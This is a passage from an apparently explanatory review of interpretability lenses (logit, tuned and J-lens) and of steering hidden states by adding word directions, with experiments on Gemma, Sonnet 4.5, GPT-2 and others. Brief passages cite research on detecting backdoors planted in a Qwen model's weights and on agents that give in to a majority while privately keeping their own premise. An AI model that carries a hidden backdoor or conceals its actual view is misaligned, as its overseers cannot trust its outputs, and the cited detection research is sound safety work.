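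The languages a model is trained on also matter. Bayazit and colleagues found that English competed strongly with the target language in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and less still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared Qwen-3, a Chinese model, with two models trained for Japanese, and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English words at an earlier layer on a set of science questions in English. Japanese and Chinese were indistinguishable in the lens output there because they share many characters. The paper presents its lens readings as suggestive, not as evidence of cause.

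Some of the English words that the lens shows may not express a concept. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) added up the probability that the lens gave to English function words (grammatical words such as "the"). On prompts going from English to Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, this total rose from 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by layer 33. Copying states between prompts also showed English setting in at about the same layers. The study interprets this as the model defaulting to English in its middle layers and only later committing to the target language. However, because these prompts involve English from the start, they are weaker evidence that a model brings in English unprompted than the French-to-Chinese prompts, which contained none.

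### Answers before the written reasoning

Chat models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and we can use the lens to check whether they need these steps. Information never moves leftwards, so the cells above the question can't contain anything from reasoning that the model writes later. If the answer is already readable there, the model must have worked it out, or at least guessed it, from the question alone.

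Zahedi and colleagues ran this check with MicroLens, the program they also used for the Dallas prompt. It displays the hidden states as a grid. Users can read any cell with the logit lens or the J-lens, edit it, and rerun the layers above. All the experiments use Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. The experiments include only questions that the model answers correctly and words that are single tokens.

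In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House and told to think step by step. The logit lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 27, before the model had written "Australia" or anything else. A landmark outside the capital was chosen because, with a landmark in Canberra, the lens might just have shown the city where the landmark stands.

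Zahedi and colleagues then tried 400 questions, 100 of each of four types. Retrieval questions need one fact, such as a country's capital. Multi-hop questions need two, such as the country where a celebrity was born and that country's currency. Serial questions involve several steps of deduction or keeping track of a changing situation. Ordering questions involve arranging objects according to a list of clues. They counted an answer as readable if the lens ranked it first at any layer, on any token before the reasoning began.

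This criterion is easy to meet, because a long question has more than a thousand cells and a word needs to come first in only one of them. So they also chose a plausible wrong answer for each question, such as Lisbon instead of Madrid, and counted how often the lens ranked it first. Where a question had several wrong answers, they used the one the lens ranked highest.

| Type of question | Answered correctly | Right answer ranked first by the logit lens | Wrong answer ranked first |
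|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 80 | 89% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop | 44 | 39% | at most 5% |
| Serial | 73 | 53% | at most 5% |
| Ordering | 61 | 7% | 16–20% |

The figures for wrong answers cover both lenses. For the first three types, the gap is too large for the lens to be picking up only the kind of word the question calls for. When the answer did appear in the lens's output, it typically first appeared at layer 25 or 26, about three quarters of the way up. The multi-hop result of 39 per cent is 17 of only 44 questions.

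On the ordering puzzles, the lens ranked a wrong answer first more often than the right one. Each puzzle names all the candidates, so the lens can pick them up as words the model has just read, and when several candidates are wrong, there are several chances for a wrong one to rank first. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that the model leaned towards wrong answers. The right answer was among the lens's top five words for only 10 per cent of these puzzles. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model solves them while it writes the steps.

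The percentages might be lower for questions in general. The experiment included only questions the model got right, and those probably tend to be ones it can answer immediately.

The model also may not use an answer that the lens can read. For example, "Canberra" could be readable at the question mark, but the model could still work out the capital again from "Australia" in its own reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment and say they haven't shown that the model uses the early answer. They propose replacing the answer in the question's cells with a different one to see whether this changes the written reasoning or only the final answer.

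## Why do early-layer readings fail, and what do corrected lenses recover?

On the Mars question, the logit lens showed only fragments in the lower 58 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, and it does even worse on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Including the model's own last layer in the reading helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues ran this extended version on a passage with GPT-Neo-2.7B, they saw no sensible predictions below layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models of that period, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the input token.

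In GPT-2, by contrast, the input tokens almost never appeared among the top words. The same method can therefore show the input in one model and a guess at the output in another. Someone who sees "Dallas" in the Dallas column can't tell from the reading alone whether it is the input or a guess at the output.

### Favoured tokens and drifting coordinates

The logit lens consistently gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. If its readings at a layer accurately reflected the model's prediction at that point, each token's probability, averaged over a large amount of text, should match its average in the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits between the two sets of averages at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differ by only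 0.0068 bits. Part of the apparent change in the model's prediction between layers is therefore a shift that one could predict without seeing the text.

One cause is that the lens leaves out what the later layers add, which may be much the same vector for every state. In the toy vocabulary, with cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1) and car = (−1, 0), suppose the later layers always add (3, 0). The lens decodes the state (0, 2) as "dog", but the final state is (3, 2), so the model predicts "cat". The lens will score "cat" too low on every text, and adding (3, 0) before decoding would fix this.

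The other cause is representational drift, where a feature's direction changes from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues looked for drift by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers' hidden states. Each matrix records how much each number in the hidden state varies across texts and which numbers vary together. In Pythia 12B, two numbers that begin to vary enormously at layer 4 dominated the comparison. After removing them, Belrose and colleagues found that the matrices became steadily less similar as the number of layers between them increased. This is indirect evidence of drift, because the matrices would also change if each layer added new information along unused directions while existing features kept theirs.

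### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

The vector b approximates what the later layers add on average, and A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. In the toy model, training would have to set A to the quarter turn that takes the rotated state (−1, 2) back to (2, 1). In a model with 2,560 numbers per state, A and b together contain about 6.6 million numbers per layer.

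Training adjusts only A and b and leaves the model unchanged. A starts as the identity and b as zero, which gives the logit lens, and each step changes them to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities for the same token. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the word that comes next, learning facts that the model doesn't use in its prediction doesn't reduce the divergence.

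The corrected lens was much less biased than the logit lens and closer to the final output in every model family tested. A correction trained on one layer also worked on nearby layers with only a small loss. The loss grew as the layers' covariance matrices became less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This strengthens the case for drift, because it shows that a correction gradually works less well on layers further from the one it was trained on.

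But a lens can predict the final output very well without showing what the current state contains. If a state at layer 20 contains Mars and the model will later output "red", training rewards the tuned lens for showing "red".

### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from what a state does to the output. Take the hidden state of token t at layer l, add a tiny vector δ to it, and rerun the layers above. The final state of t changes, and so do the final states of later tokens, because attention carries the change to them. For a small enough δ, the change at a token t′ is

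change in final state at t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) δ

The expression in brackets is the Jacobian, a square matrix with one row and one column for each number in a state. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the final state's i-th number changes with the j-th number of the state at layer l. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes one row of the matrix per backward pass.

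The Jacobian is different for every prompt and every pair of tokens, because the later layers aren't linear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, tokens t and tokens t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. On Sonnet 4.5, they stop one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

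Each word still has a single direction at each layer. Leaving out the normalisation, the score of word w is

u_w · (J_l h) = (J_lᵀ u_w) · h

where J_lᵀ is the transpose of J_l, with rows and columns exchanged. So the J-lens direction of a word is J_lᵀ u_w, its unembedding row carried back to layer l. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the exact version for models like Gemma, which multiplies u_w by the learned factors of the final normalisation first.

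In the rotation example, the last layer turns (x, y) into (y, −x), so its Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying the stored state (−1, 2) by this Jacobian gives (2, 1), which produces the correct scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −2 for car. The Jacobian's transpose has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the word directions by the transpose moves cat from (1, 0) to (0, 1), dog to (−1, 0) and car to (0, −1), which are the directions we found earlier by rotating them by hand. The J-lens is exact here because a rotation has the same Jacobian everywhere.

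In a real model, the lens is an approximation for two reasons. The Jacobian describes the effects of tiny changes to the state, but the lens multiplies the whole state by it. The average also keeps only the effects a direction has on text in general. If a direction makes "Texas" more likely on almost every text but "Austin" only on questions about capitals, the average keeps the effect on "Texas" but little of the effect on "Austin".

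Including later tokens makes sense for a concept like Texas, because the token after "Dallas" is "is" and Texas matters only to what the model says further on. It is less clear how much the later tokens contribute. Gurnee and colleagues also tried versions with only the same token or only later ones, and describe the results as fairly consistent. Neel Nanda, in his review of the same results, thought that versions limited to one token beat the logit lens only mildly and that most of the gain came from later tokens. He added that Gurnee and colleagues found even the single-token version looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

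### Three lenses on known intermediate concepts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance: two-step questions, associations, prompts in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry, and text with typos. Each concept was a single token. They applied the lenses at one chosen token in each prompt.

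Their measure, pass@k, is the share of concepts that appear among the lens's top k words in at least one layer. If three concepts have best ranks of 1, 4 and 30, pass@1 is 33 per cent, pass@5 is 67 per cent and pass@100 is 100 per cent. They combined the results for many values of k into one score.

The J-lens did best on all six sets, modestly ahead of the logit lens on two-step questions and associations and well ahead on the other four. The tuned lens did worst, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. The next token in those two sets was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that mainly shows the next token was unlikely to recover the concept.

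Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens matched the model's next-token predictions, and the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. They consider the J-lens's weaker match a virtue, which is reasonable if the goal is to find intermediate concepts, but it also means that which lens is better depends on what it is used for.

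Comparing the lenses shows where in the model they differ. Depths are percentages, with 100 at the top of the model.

| Depth | J-lens and logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Word directions nearly perpendicular, readings unrelated | Word directions close to the logit lens's (cosine about 0.9), but different readings |
| 38–58 | Cosine rises from near 0 to about 0.7, but the top words still mostly differ | Differs from both |
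| 62–92 | Readings converge | Still differs from both |
| Last few layers | Agree | Agrees with both |

The J-lens improves most on the logit lens between 38 and 58 per cent depth, where it begins to show intermediate concepts and the logit lens mostly doesn't. On the Mars question, it showed "color" in this range, before "Mars" and "red". On the mental arithmetic prompt, it showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers than those where both lenses showed "nine" and "seven". The logit lens starts to work above 62 per cent, and from there their readings increasingly match.

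In the top right cell of the table, the tuned lens has nearly the same word directions as the logit lens but gives different readings because it adds the same vector, b, to every state, whatever the text is. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the two lenses gave almost identical readings in these layers, so the matrix A had almost no effect. The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens there only because of b.

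This strengthens the suspicion that the constant b alone produced the very common tokens that Gupta and colleagues found in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. It doesn't refute their finding, because Gurnee and colleagues studied Sonnet 4.5 rather than Pythia. Still, anyone who reads early layers with a tuned lens should repeat the reading without b.

### Why the tuned lens skips to the output

On the Mars question, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the layers. "Mars" also appeared at some layers, but ranked lower. The tuned lens and the J-lens both multiply the state by a matrix, so the difference between their readings must come from how the matrices are obtained.

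According to Nanda, the tuned lens learns what tends to follow from a state, including everything the later layers will compute from it, while the Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off new computation in those layers. To illustrate the difference with a toy model, let m be the amount of Mars in a state. The skip connections carry m to the final state unchanged, and a later neuron adds red in the amount 4 × max(0, m − 1), so it responds only when m is above 1. Out of 100 prompts, 99 have m = 0 and one has m = 2. On that prompt, the final state has 2 of Mars and 4 of red, and the model outputs "red".

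A straight line fitted to predict the final amount of red from m goes through (0, 0) and (2, 4), so its slope is 2. At m = 2, the line gives 4 for red, which beats Mars, so this method shows the model's answer. The slope of the neuron itself is 0 on 99 prompts and 4 on one, so its average is 0.04. Using this average on the same state gives 0.08 for red and 2 for Mars, so this method shows what the model is about to compute the answer from.

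If m were normally distributed, the two slopes would be equal by Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar relation to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, and works out how they differ when the states aren't normally distributed or the later layers aren't linear. The concepts people usually want to find, such as Mars, are absent from nearly all text, so their distributions are very far from normal.

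*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) treats the two lenses as complementary, since the tuned lens recovers what the model will eventually output and the other recovers what the state represents locally. The tuned lens may be the right choice for studying when a model's answer becomes fixed. It would be a poor choice for finding "Texas", because it would tend to show "Austin".

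### Texas at layer 7

On Gemma-3-4B-it, the J-lens made a large difference. Zahedi and colleagues wrote questions like the Dallas one about other cities and kept those the model answered correctly, 25 about US states and 30 about countries. For each lens, they then looked for the first layer where the state or country was among the top five words.

| Median first layer (of 34) | J-lens | Logit lens |
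|---|---|---|
| US state, at the city token | 7 | 22 |
| Country, at the city token | 15 | 24 |
| US state, at the last token | 23 | 25 |

The control was a wrong state, such as California for the Dallas question. It never entered the top five of either lens at the city token, so the J-lens wasn't just showing American states in general.

The gap is fifteen layers at "Dallas" but only two at "is". Zahedi and colleagues explain that the logit lens shows what a token is about to predict, and "Dallas" isn't about to predict "Texas", while the J-lens also shows what a token passes on to later ones. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" was in the J-lens's top five from layer 6, but "Dallas" remained the top word through layer 27, so someone looking only at top words would have missed "Texas" for 22 layers.

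At the last token, the J-lens showed the state before the capital on 92 per cent of the US questions. On the country questions, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77 per cent of cases, as one would expect if the model had memorised the capital along with the city. The model may therefore not always take two steps when a question has two.

The early readings at "Dallas" might instead reflect what later layers usually do. J_l includes the effect of all the layers above l, so if those layers often turn "Dallas" into "Texas" on ordinary text, the J-lens could show Texas at layer 7 before the model has worked it out. The averaging should limit this, as it limited red in the toy model, but readings alone can't rule it out.

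The J-lens helped much less on step-by-step questions. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the J-lens ranked the right answer first on 92 per cent of the retrieval questions, 43 per cent of the multi-hop ones, 63 per cent of the serial ones and 5 per cent of the ordering puzzles. These figures are all within about ten points of the logit lens's. When an answer was readable, the J-lens typically showed it one or two layers earlier than the logit lens did. These answers appear at a depth where the two lenses had begun to converge in Sonnet 4.5.

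The J-lens also fails to find some words even at their own token. When Gemma-3-4B-it had to give the opposite of an English word or translate it into French, the J-lens at layer 4 ranked that word only about 200th. Words with more meanings in WordNet, a dictionary database, ranked worse, with correlations of 0.45 for the antonym task and 0.71 for translation. "Flat" has 24 meanings there and "decorative" has one. Zahedi and colleagues attribute the failure to averaging across texts. The effects of "flat" differ from text to text and partly cancel out, while a country's name has much the same effect in every text, so its direction survives. The J-lens ranked country names first or second at their own token from layer 1.

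### A replication on Qwen and a failure on GPT-2

Anthropic sent Nanda a draft in advance, and he and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model with 64 layers. Using only 25 passages, they reproduced several of the experiments. They also found that after the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean", and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". The same tokens appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and other ambiguous sentences. They appeared much less often when extra text made the meaning clear.

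Qwen's vocabulary happens to have single tokens for such phrases, while an English model might represent the same thing without a token for it. The researchers call this finding preliminary. The tokens also appeared fairly often in ordinary chat, and the researchers don't yet know whether that is because the chats contained ambiguous sentences.

In a test on GPT-2, however, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The tester, who says they are neither an AI researcher nor a developer, used both lenses on 60 prompts and recorded how each ranked the model's own next token. In the small version of GPT-2, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers below the top. Its median rank was in the thousands in the lower layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In the medium version, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other. It also did worse at predicting the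 tokens up to five places ahead, a task that should have suited it better. At layer 9 of the small model, it gave those tokens a probability several thousand times lower than the logit lens did.

The code was probably not at fault. It reproduced the logit lens's results exactly when the identity matrix replaced J_l, and its Jacobians matched the changes caused by small edits to the network.

Much of the conflict arises because the tests measured different things. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, but that test also scores a lens on how well it predicts the text. After "Dallas", a text may well continue with ", and the new mayor". A lens that shows "Texas" there would score badly even if the model's internal state did contain the concept of Texas. The GPT-2 test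 included no prompts with known intermediate concepts, so it doesn't show whether the J-lens can find such concepts in that model.

A bias toward common tokens also distorts such scores. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and the tester found that this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Without it, the right token's typical rank at the lowest layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, but much of the apparent predictive ability of both lenses came from this bias.

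The tester also set 99 per cent of the entries of J_l to zero, and the J-lens then did better at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces, and the ranks had improved because commas are often the right answer.

Testing for known intermediates avoids this problem, since "Mars" is not a common token. But a concept only has to reach the top k at one of many layers, so some will do so by chance when k is large. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise, corrects for this. It counts how often a concept is in the top 100 words and subtracts the same count for a control concept, averaged over a range of layers that the researchers fixed in advance.

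A corrected lens also has less to improve on GPT-2, because the logit lens already works unusually well there. GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters and may not compute many intermediate concepts. Nanda recommends testing a new J-lens on two-step questions that the model can answer without writing out any reasoning, but it may be hard to find enough of these for GPT-2.

The amount of fitting data is a less likely explanation. On Sonnet 4.5, ten passages were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses on known intermediates, and on GPT-2, increasing the number from 30 to 150 made little difference. The choice of tokens mattered more. The first few tokens of a passage have abnormal hidden states, and leaving out the first 32 improved the J-lens's typical rank in GPT-2's early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the J-lens still lost. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Anthropic's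 published code leaves out the first 16. A lens should also be fitted to the same version of the model that it will be used to read. For its main results on Gemma, *Silent Dissent* fitted a new lens to the chat model, because the published one came from the version without chat training.

The J-lens helped only partly when Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for backdoors in the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. In 10 of 12 cases, it gave the word that reveals the backdoor a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. But it rarely improved the word's rank when all layers were combined, because it pushed the same unrelated tokens up in many layers. Results on differences between hidden states were mixed.

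They had more success with the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts hidden states into eight groups, averages the Jacobian within each group, and then combines the eight averages, giving little or negative weight to those that produce incoherent words. In all 12 cases, the word ranked higher with the J++-lens than with the logit lens. But choosing the weights requires questions with known intermediate concepts, so the J++-lens partly loses an advantage of the logit lens, which isn't trained to find anything.

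### Is the first third of a model empty?

Even the J-lens showed mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Its scores over the vocabulary formed a bell curve there, with no words standing out. In later layers, a few words scored far higher than the rest. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to detect it. People often avoid the problem by reading from later layers. *U-Space* (2026), for example, takes its readings two thirds of the way through every model it studies.

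The lens itself seems to be part of the problem. In early layers, the J-lens directions of all the words lie in a small part of the space. If they all lay on one line, every state would give either the same ranking of words or its exact reverse, and we could learn almost nothing about the text from the lens. With a few more dimensions we could learn more, but still not much. Averaging across texts could cause this, since an early state has many layers ahead of it, and its effects may depend so much on the text that they mostly cancel out.

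Gurnee and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a country that doesn't exist, whose embedding was a blend of two real ones:

blend = (1 − α) × embedding of country B + α × embedding of country A

They raised α from 0 to 1, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the state had moved along the straight line from the pure B state (0) to the pure A state (1).

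In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, so a blend of 40 per cent A gave a state roughly 40 per cent of the way along. From about 38 per cent of the model's depth, the state stayed close to one country as α rose, then jumped to the other at a threshold. At the most ambiguous blend, the early states were near the middle, while most of the later ones were near one end or the other, and which end depended on the sentence. The change happened gradually across layers, and the range of α over which the state switched narrowed steeply between about 21 and 42 per cent of the model's depth.

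This shows that something changes in the model at around the depth where the J-lens starts to work, so that boundary isn't purely an artefact of the lens. But the experiment measures when the model settles on one country, not when its states first contain information about the countries. The early states already contained such information, since they moved along the line as α changed. With an unblended country, the J-lens could show the name after only a few layers.

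Evidence from Gemma-3-4B-it suggests that the first third of its layers is not empty, and that the J-lens shows some of the words there and misses others. The J-lens typically showed the right US state from layer 7 of 34, about a fifth of the way up, although the state was not in the prompt and the model had to recall it. In the antonym and translation tasks, the lens missed a word that must have been present, because copying that token's whole hidden state from another prompt changed the answer in 80 to 88 per cent of cases.

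Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open for Sonnet 4.5. Most plausibly, both explanations are partly right, with the name of the current token present from the start and more abstract concepts forming later, including some that the lens does not detect. One could test this by measuring the Jacobian from an early layer only to the middle of the model, then using the middle layer's J-lens to translate the result into words. If concepts like Mars appeared in the first third with this method, it would mean the ordinary J-lens had missed them because the output was too far away.

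## What happens when a word's unembedding direction is added to a hidden state?

The simplest way to edit a hidden state is a push, which adds one word's direction to it:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ d_w

Here d_w is the direction of word w, scaled to length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state. The number α sets the size of the push as a fraction of that length, and a negative α pushes away from the word. Zahedi and colleagues use this formula in MicroLens, with either the unembedding direction or the J-lens direction as d_w.

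In a toy example, the word cat has the direction (1, 0), dog has the direction (0, 1), and the hidden state is (3, 4), which has length 5. The state's score is 3 for cat and 4 for dog. A push towards cat with α = 0.2 adds 0.2 × 5 × (1, 0) = (1, 0), so the new state is (4, 4) and the two words tie. With α = 1, the push adds (5, 0) to the original state, giving (8, 4), and the score for cat is twice the score for dog.

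In a real model, α = 1 is a very large push. If the state starts out perpendicular to the word's direction, the pushed state has a cosine of α / √(1 + α²) with it, which is 0.71 for α = 1 and 0.20 for α = 0.2. In Llama-2, a word with a cosine of 0.10 was already about 1,000 times as probable as one with a cosine of 0.05. *How to train your model organism* (2026) added an honesty vector at every token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model often wrote incoherent text once the vector was longer than the median hidden state. *VERS* (2026) uses α = 1 on a small reasoning model, but only at paragraph boundaries in the model's written reasoning.

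### How the added vector reaches the output

The skip connections carry the added vector unchanged to the final state, where it raises the scores of w and of words whose unembedding rows point in similar directions.

But the later layers keep adding vectors, and the final normalisation divides by the size of the total, so the push ends up as a smaller share of the state. To estimate roughly how much smaller, suppose that the 69 vectors that make up Gemma-3-4B-it's final state all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another and to the push. A sum of n such vectors has length √n. The state after layer 8 is a sum of 17 vectors, so its length is √17 = 4.1, and a push with α = 1 has the same length. The final state then has length √(69 + 17) = 9.3, and its cosine with the word's direction is 4.1 / 9.3 = 0.44. The same push after layer 33 would give a cosine of 0.70.

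If later layers add longer vectors than earlier ones, the effect of an early push shrinks more. For example, if the state grows tenfold between the push and the output, its cosine with the word's direction drops to about 0.1. Based on the Llama-2 figures, that could still be enough to rank the word first.

The push also changes the input to the later layers, so their output changes too. They work from a normalised copy of the hidden state, so a push with α = 1 in a perpendicular direction shrinks everything else they receive to 71 per cent of its former size. Raising α from 100 to 1,000 hardly changes what these layers add to the hidden state, because the normalised copies are nearly identical, but the skip connections carry ten times as much of the word forward. A big enough push should therefore succeed at any layer. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and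 colleagues, 2024) reports this result in GPT-2 small with a similar edit. At a fixed moderate strength, the edit worked much better in later layers, but at high enough strengths it worked nearly every time at every layer.

### Pushing the last token towards a different answer

Zahedi and colleagues tested pushes on Gemma-3-4B-it with four tasks. Each prompt gave five solved examples and then a new item, such as "France", whose correct answer was "Paris". They pushed the hidden state of the last token towards the answer to another item, such as "Tokyo", with α = 1. A push succeeded if that word became the model's top prediction. The table gives the first layer, out of 34, from which pushes succeeded on at least 90 per cent of items.

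| Task | Unembedding direction | J-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 |
| Word to its opposite | 7 | 22 |
| English to French | 8 | 27 |

Adding random directions succeeded on at most 4 per cent of items at any layer, so disrupting the state with a large vector isn't enough. The unembedding direction did best at layers 7 to 9, where it succeeded on every item and the J-lens direction succeeded on at most 7 per cent. A small pilot on capitals with Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, showed a similar gap. The unembedding direction succeeded from layer 6 and the J-lens direction from layer 21.

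Layer 7 is far below the layers where the logit lens is useful for reading this model. On the step-by-step questions, the lens typically first showed the answer at layer 25 or 26. Evidently, a word's direction can steer the model at a layer where the lens can't yet read the answer. Reading requires the model to have already represented the answer at that layer, in the coordinates the unembedding uses, while an added direction only has to persist to the final layer.

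### Why the J-lens direction does worse

A word's unembedding direction and its J-lens direction have little in common until late in the model. Their cosine similarity, averaged over the 203 target words, was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33.

The unembedding direction beat the J-lens direction almost every time in the experiment, which is surprising because in theory the J-lens direction should work best. If we ignore the final normalisation, adding a small vector at layer l should change the score of w by the vector's dot product with the J-lens direction, J_lᵀ u_w. For a given length, this change is largest when the vector points along the J-lens direction. A vector of the same length along the unembedding direction should produce that maximum change multiplied by the cosine between the two directions, so at layer 8 it should have only 6 per cent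 of the effect.

Zahedi and colleagues' explanation is that the J-lens direction represents what later layers usually turn into the word. It is therefore an input for further reasoning, and at the last token no reasoning remains to use it. In layers near the top, the J-lens and unembedding directions converge, so adding the J-lens direction becomes much like adding the unembedding direction and starts to work.

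This is plausible but probably incomplete, since 26 layers remain above layer 8 and could still turn the input into the word. The size of the push may matter just as much. The Jacobian describes the effect of tiny changes, but these pushes were as long as the hidden state itself. Later layers normalise their input, so their response levels off as a push grows, while the contribution through the skip connections keeps growing. Large pushes should favour the unembedding direction, which can raise the word's score through the skip connections alone. The Jacobian is also an average over ordinary text and over effects on later tokens, so it may be inaccurate for the last token of a quiz prompt. Repeating the experiment with much smaller values of α would help to separate these explanations. If size is the main problem, the J-lens direction should raise the word's score more than the unembedding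 direction does when α is small.

### Controlling the output is not the same as changing the reasoning

The pushes towards "Tokyo" would succeed even if every later layer did nothing, because the skip connections would carry the added vector straight to the unembedding matrix. So a successful push can't show that any later layer used the concept of Tokyo. Replacing Texas with California was a better test of reasoning, because the model answered "Sacramento", a word the researcher hadn't put in.

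Adding a vector at the last layer has much the same effect as choosing the next word. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors trained to improve a model's accuracy on reasoning problems. The vector for the last layer of a Qwen model mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the response. Starting the response with "To", without any vector, gave a substantial part of the same improvement.

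The MicroLens pushes show that the layers from about 8 upwards don't erase or garble a word's unembedding direction. This supports the argument that the layers share one set of coordinates with the output. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) report related evidence from two models of different sizes. They fitted a linear map from one model's unembedding rows to the other's, then applied it to steering vectors for the hidden layers. The translated vectors could still steer the second model, which would be hard to explain if the hidden layers used coordinates unrelated to those of the unembedding matrix. But neither result shows that the model itself writes "Tokyo" along this direction at layer 8.

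### Pushing earlier tokens

A vector added at an earlier token can influence the answer only if attention carries its effect to the last token. Whether that happens depends on what the later layers respond to, so the unembedding direction probably doesn't have the same advantage at an earlier token as it does at the last one.

The best evidence comes from *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), in which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained a small network to convert images into vectors for GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. These vectors take the place of token embeddings. They then showed the model photographs of dogs and pushed the hidden states of the image tokens covering the dog towards "cat", with α = 0.2. They tried 12 images at two layers each. With the J-lens direction, the score of "cat" overtook that of "dog" in 22 to 24 of the 24 cases,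 and the model's written answers changed to match. With the unembedding direction, at most one case changed, no more than with a random direction.

The J-lens push seems to have changed how the model identified the animal, without making it answer "cat" to every question. When asked about the animal's colour, the model still correctly gave the dog's colour in 11 of 12 cases. Applying the same push to the question tokens instead of the image tokens changed no answers.

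These results may not generalise. Image tokens start out almost perpendicular to text tokens in this model, so unembedding directions may suit them unusually badly. The J-lens direction also failed in three smaller systems built on Qwen3 models, where it changed at most one case in 12 at any strength. Those models differ from GLM-5.2 in family and training as well as size, so the cause of the failure is unclear.

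An experiment with text gave a similar result for the J-lens direction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought in it, and asked what it noticed. They added the J-lens direction of a word such as "lightning" at every token of the user's message. In most trials the model named the right word when its response came to identifying the thought, but didn't say it earlier. The added vector was therefore available to later tokens without making the model say the word immediately, unlike a push that makes "Tokyo" the next word.

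### Lenses as tools for controlling a model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the logit lens and the tuned lens as largely useless for intervention. The MicroLens pushes contradict this for single output words, and so does a 2024 comparison by Bhalla and colleagues. They turned both lenses into editing methods and tested them against several others on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are now old and small models.

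Their lens edit isn't quite the push described above. They converted the hidden state into a score for every word, raised one score to a multiple of the highest one, and converted the scores back into a hidden state. No state matches an arbitrary list of scores exactly, so they used a pseudoinverse, which finds the closest match. If W_U is the unembedding matrix and the pseudoinverse keeps all its dimensions, raising the score of word w moves the state along

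(W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ u_w

Except for a constant factor and the subtraction of a mean, W_Uᵀ W_U is the covariance matrix that Park and colleagues used to turn reading directions into writing directions. So this edit, unlike the MicroLens push, corrects for the overlap between words.

However, converting a state to scores and back changed it even without an edit, by 52 per cent of its length in Gemma-2-2B, 22 per cent in GPT-2 small and almost nothing in Llama-2-7B.

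Bhalla and colleagues wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about the next ten years, and tried to make the models mention one of ten topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco. An edit succeeded if the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B rated the text for coherence, which covered grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94. To compare methods fairly, the researchers measured each edit's size as a fraction of the state's length, as α does for a push.

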